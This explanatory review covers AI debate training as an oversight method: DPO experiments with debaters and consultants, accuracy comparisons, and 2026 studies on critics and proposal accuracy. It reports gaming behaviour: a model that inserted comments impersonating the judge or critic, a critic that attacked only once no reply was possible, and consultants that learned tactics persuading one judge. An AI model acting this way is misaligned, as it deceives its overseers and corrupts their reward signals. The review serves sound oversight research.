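Suppose two transcripts share one opening speech and two others share a different one. The judge's confidence in the target's answer is 0.9 and 0.7 in the first pair, and 0.6 in both transcripts of the second. Each opening speech gets the average of its two transcripts' scores, so the two speeches score 0.8 and 0.6. Each closing speech appears in only one transcript, so it gets that transcript's score.

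To make use of the size of that gap, which ordinary DPO ignores, the team set a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech:

σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

C₀ and C₁ are the two speeches' scores, and γ controls how strongly the difference between them affects the target. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number z into a probability. For debate the team set γ to 7. The opening speeches have a target of σ(7 × 0.2) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. The two closing speeches that both scored 0.6 have a target of 0.5, meaning no preference. With ordinary DPO, the target would be 1 whenever one speech scored higher, however small the margin.

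The target also determines when training stops raising the ratio between the two speeches' probabilities. With β at 0.5, the model reaches a preference of 0.80 once it has multiplied that ratio by about 16. Ordinary DPO has a target of 1, which no finite change can reach, so it keeps raising the ratio on every pair, including those where the judge barely preferred one speech.

The team also tried basing the target on the logarithm of the judge's confidence or on its log odds. Log odds give great weight to changes near certainty, so moving the judge from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than moving it from 50% to 90%. Models trained either way beat one trained with ordinary DPO but lost narrowly to the model trained on plain confidence.

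Training ran for two rounds. Each round added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, with three pairs for each side of each question. The consultants went through the same process without an opponent.

### Accuracy rose with debate training but not with consultancy training

The team tested the models on 433 questions. The debater's win rate against the other checkpoints rose from 31% at the start of DPO to 67% at the end. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the same period (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge had never trained on these debaters' speeches, and no one had told the debaters which answers were correct, so the gain in accuracy was a by-product of learning to win.

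Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end. Judge accuracy showed no trend.

The p-value probably overstates the certainty of the debate result. Four points on 433 questions is about 17 more correct verdicts. Even if no verdicts had changed from correct to incorrect, a test with one verdict per question would give a p-value of around 10⁻⁵. The test must therefore have used several verdicts per question, which are not independent evidence.

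The comparison between formats was closer. The following accuracies are averages over all checkpoints. "Easier" questions are the 66% on which the finetuned model, before DPO, picked the correct answer when it could choose a side.

| Format | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
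| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate scores nine points higher than single consultancy, and seven of those points come from showing the judge both sides together. As in the interim report, most of debate's apparent advantage does not require the models to compete.

The remaining two points come almost entirely from the harder questions, where debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. This is encouraging because supervisors would need debate most on hard questions. But there were only about 150 harder questions, and "hard" here means hard for a small model.

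The 66% figure also shows that the debaters had only modest expertise. Even with access to the whole story, the model chose the correct answer less often than the judge did after reading a debate. The experiment shows a capable judge getting information from weak debaters who had the text, which is quite different from a weak judge supervising a strong system.

### What the debaters learned

In the interim report, Arnesen and colleagues found better quotations after DPO but could not tell whether having an opponent was the cause. The 2024 results make that explanation more plausible. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before DPO. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this decline was barely statistically significant. The consultant also took 98% of the quoted material in its second speech from its first, even though it was instructed to include new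 material.

The 2024 paper suggests that the difference arises because training against an opponent makes tactics such as repetition and unsupported claims less effective. An unsupported claim may persuade a judge who reads it alone but look weak next to a speech full of evidence. If a tactic works equally well for true and false answers, rewarding it makes a model more persuasive without helping the judge.

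The team then checked whether the models had learned to persuade judges in general or only the judge they trained against. They used GPT-4o, without finetuning it, to judge the same models. The win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that consultants had learned tactics that worked mainly on one judge.

Part of that gap may arise because the consultants' win rates covered a narrower range than the debaters', which lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same. Both judges also came from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so a tactic that works on both is not necessarily honest. Still, together with the figures on quotation, the result is the best evidence from the NYU experiments that competition changes what a model learns.

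### The interim prediction

Arnesen and colleagues had predicted that debate training would show a benefit only in longer debates or with more capable models. To test the effect of length, they trained another set of models for one-turn debates and consultancies. The judge was as accurate after one turn as after two.

Replies therefore seem to have contributed little, although replying to an opponent is central to the original case for debate. The transcripts do contain what look like refutations. In one example, about why a family is travelling through space, each debater says the other's argument relies on a misinterpreted quotation, so a judge who cannot see the story learns little from the exchange.

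Elasky and colleagues later found something similar with untrained debaters on code and logic problems. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttals barely changed the judge's performance. They cautioned that rebuttals might still be useful during training.

The one-turn models also allowed a cleaner comparison between debate and double consultancy, where the interim report had found no difference. Before DPO, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point of training, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint.

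Debate's advantage over consultancy thus appeared with training and did not require longer debates. This supports the idea that a model can learn better habits from an opponent even when it doesn't see the opponent's speech before giving its own. The interim data had been slight evidence against that idea. However, debate's lead over the final consultancy checkpoint was not statistically significant, so the evidence is weakest for fully trained models, which anyone choosing between the two methods would want to compare.

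It is also unclear why the 2024 experiments found an advantage that the interim ones had not. The newer base model, the modified DPO and the larger number of checkpoints trained to win could each have contributed, and the team changed them all at once.

The result may not extend far beyond reading comprehension. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate without any training on a range of tasks. They found that accuracy similarly rose with debater skill on reading comprehension, but they could not reproduce this on other kinds of task. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered the question alone.

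Whether debate helps may also depend on the kind of judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy did not help. For AI judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant gains to apparent losses.

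### Measuring the answer instead of the verdict

The NYU experiments measured how often the judge was right. The experimenters assigned the answers that the debaters argued for, so training could not make the debaters' own answers more accurate. Michael has called this a gap in the research, because the eventual aim is to train models to answer correctly, and better verdicts are a means to that.

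Several studies in 2026 therefore used proposal accuracy, or how often a model's proposed answer is correct, as their main result. The model proposes its own answer, a critic attacks it, and a judge accepts or rejects it. The control is the same process without a critic. It differs from single consultancy because no one tells the model which answer to defend.

Proposal accuracy can rise while judge accuracy falls. If 80% of proposals are correct, and the judge accepts 40% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones, the judge is right only half the time. But a correct proposal is still four times as likely to earn the reward as an incorrect one, so training continues to favour correct answers.

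Wells, Velja and colleagues observed this pattern in 2026 in a project at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on school competition mathematics, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Proposals improved more with a critic than without one, but the judge increasingly rejected correct proposals because the critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the proposal and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The main results came from a single run of each method, so they are only suggestive.

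*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how the judge scores answers. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on harder mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

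The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic trained alongside it, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. The gain from adding the critic is small, but the more important difference is that accuracy then stayed near its peak and the judge remained about as reliable as before. This matters because outside an experiment, developers would often have no answer key for deciding when to stop training.

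Some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on training the proposer. The method worked only after the team limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, much as the critic in the MATS project had overwhelmed its judge.

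Debate training has also failed outright. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used the QuALITY stories again, with a more elaborate protocol in which one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates the probability that each part is true. The models fell into uninformative strategies or exploited errors in the estimates. Guan and Hou argued that scale alone did not explain the failure, but their experiment is a weak test of that conclusion because the models had only one billion parameters and the model making the claims had at most 20 rounds of updates.

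### Whether the critic needs training

A critic might help only by providing information, in which case it would not need to be trained as an adversary. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). To approximate training with less compute, they used best-of-N on 28 programming, formal proof and visual puzzle questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. The team could then calculate which solutions would win against an ordinary critique and which would win against the most damaging of ten critiques.

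On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary critic removed the problem, and selecting the most damaging critiques brought no detectable further improvement. The team called this last result inconclusive because their samples were too small to reveal a modest benefit. They suggested that a stronger critic might matter only once the proposer had learned to get past an ordinary one.

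One of their examples shows why a more persuasive critique isn't necessarily better. A program used a formula to calculate the average length of a random walk. For a walk that starts in the middle of a line of three points and ends when it has visited both ends, the formula gives 6 steps. A weak critique also arrived at 6 and found no error. A stronger one claimed the correct answer was 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell from 59% to zero.

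The correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach an end. Each attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula was wrong, but it relied on an arithmetic error that the judge did not catch.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one, and concluded that the proposer and critic have to train together. The results may be compatible, because long training gives a proposer time to discover what a fixed critic misses, while best-of-N does not. A direct test would train two copies of the same proposer for equally long, one against a fixed critic and the other against a learning critic, with the same judge and questions.
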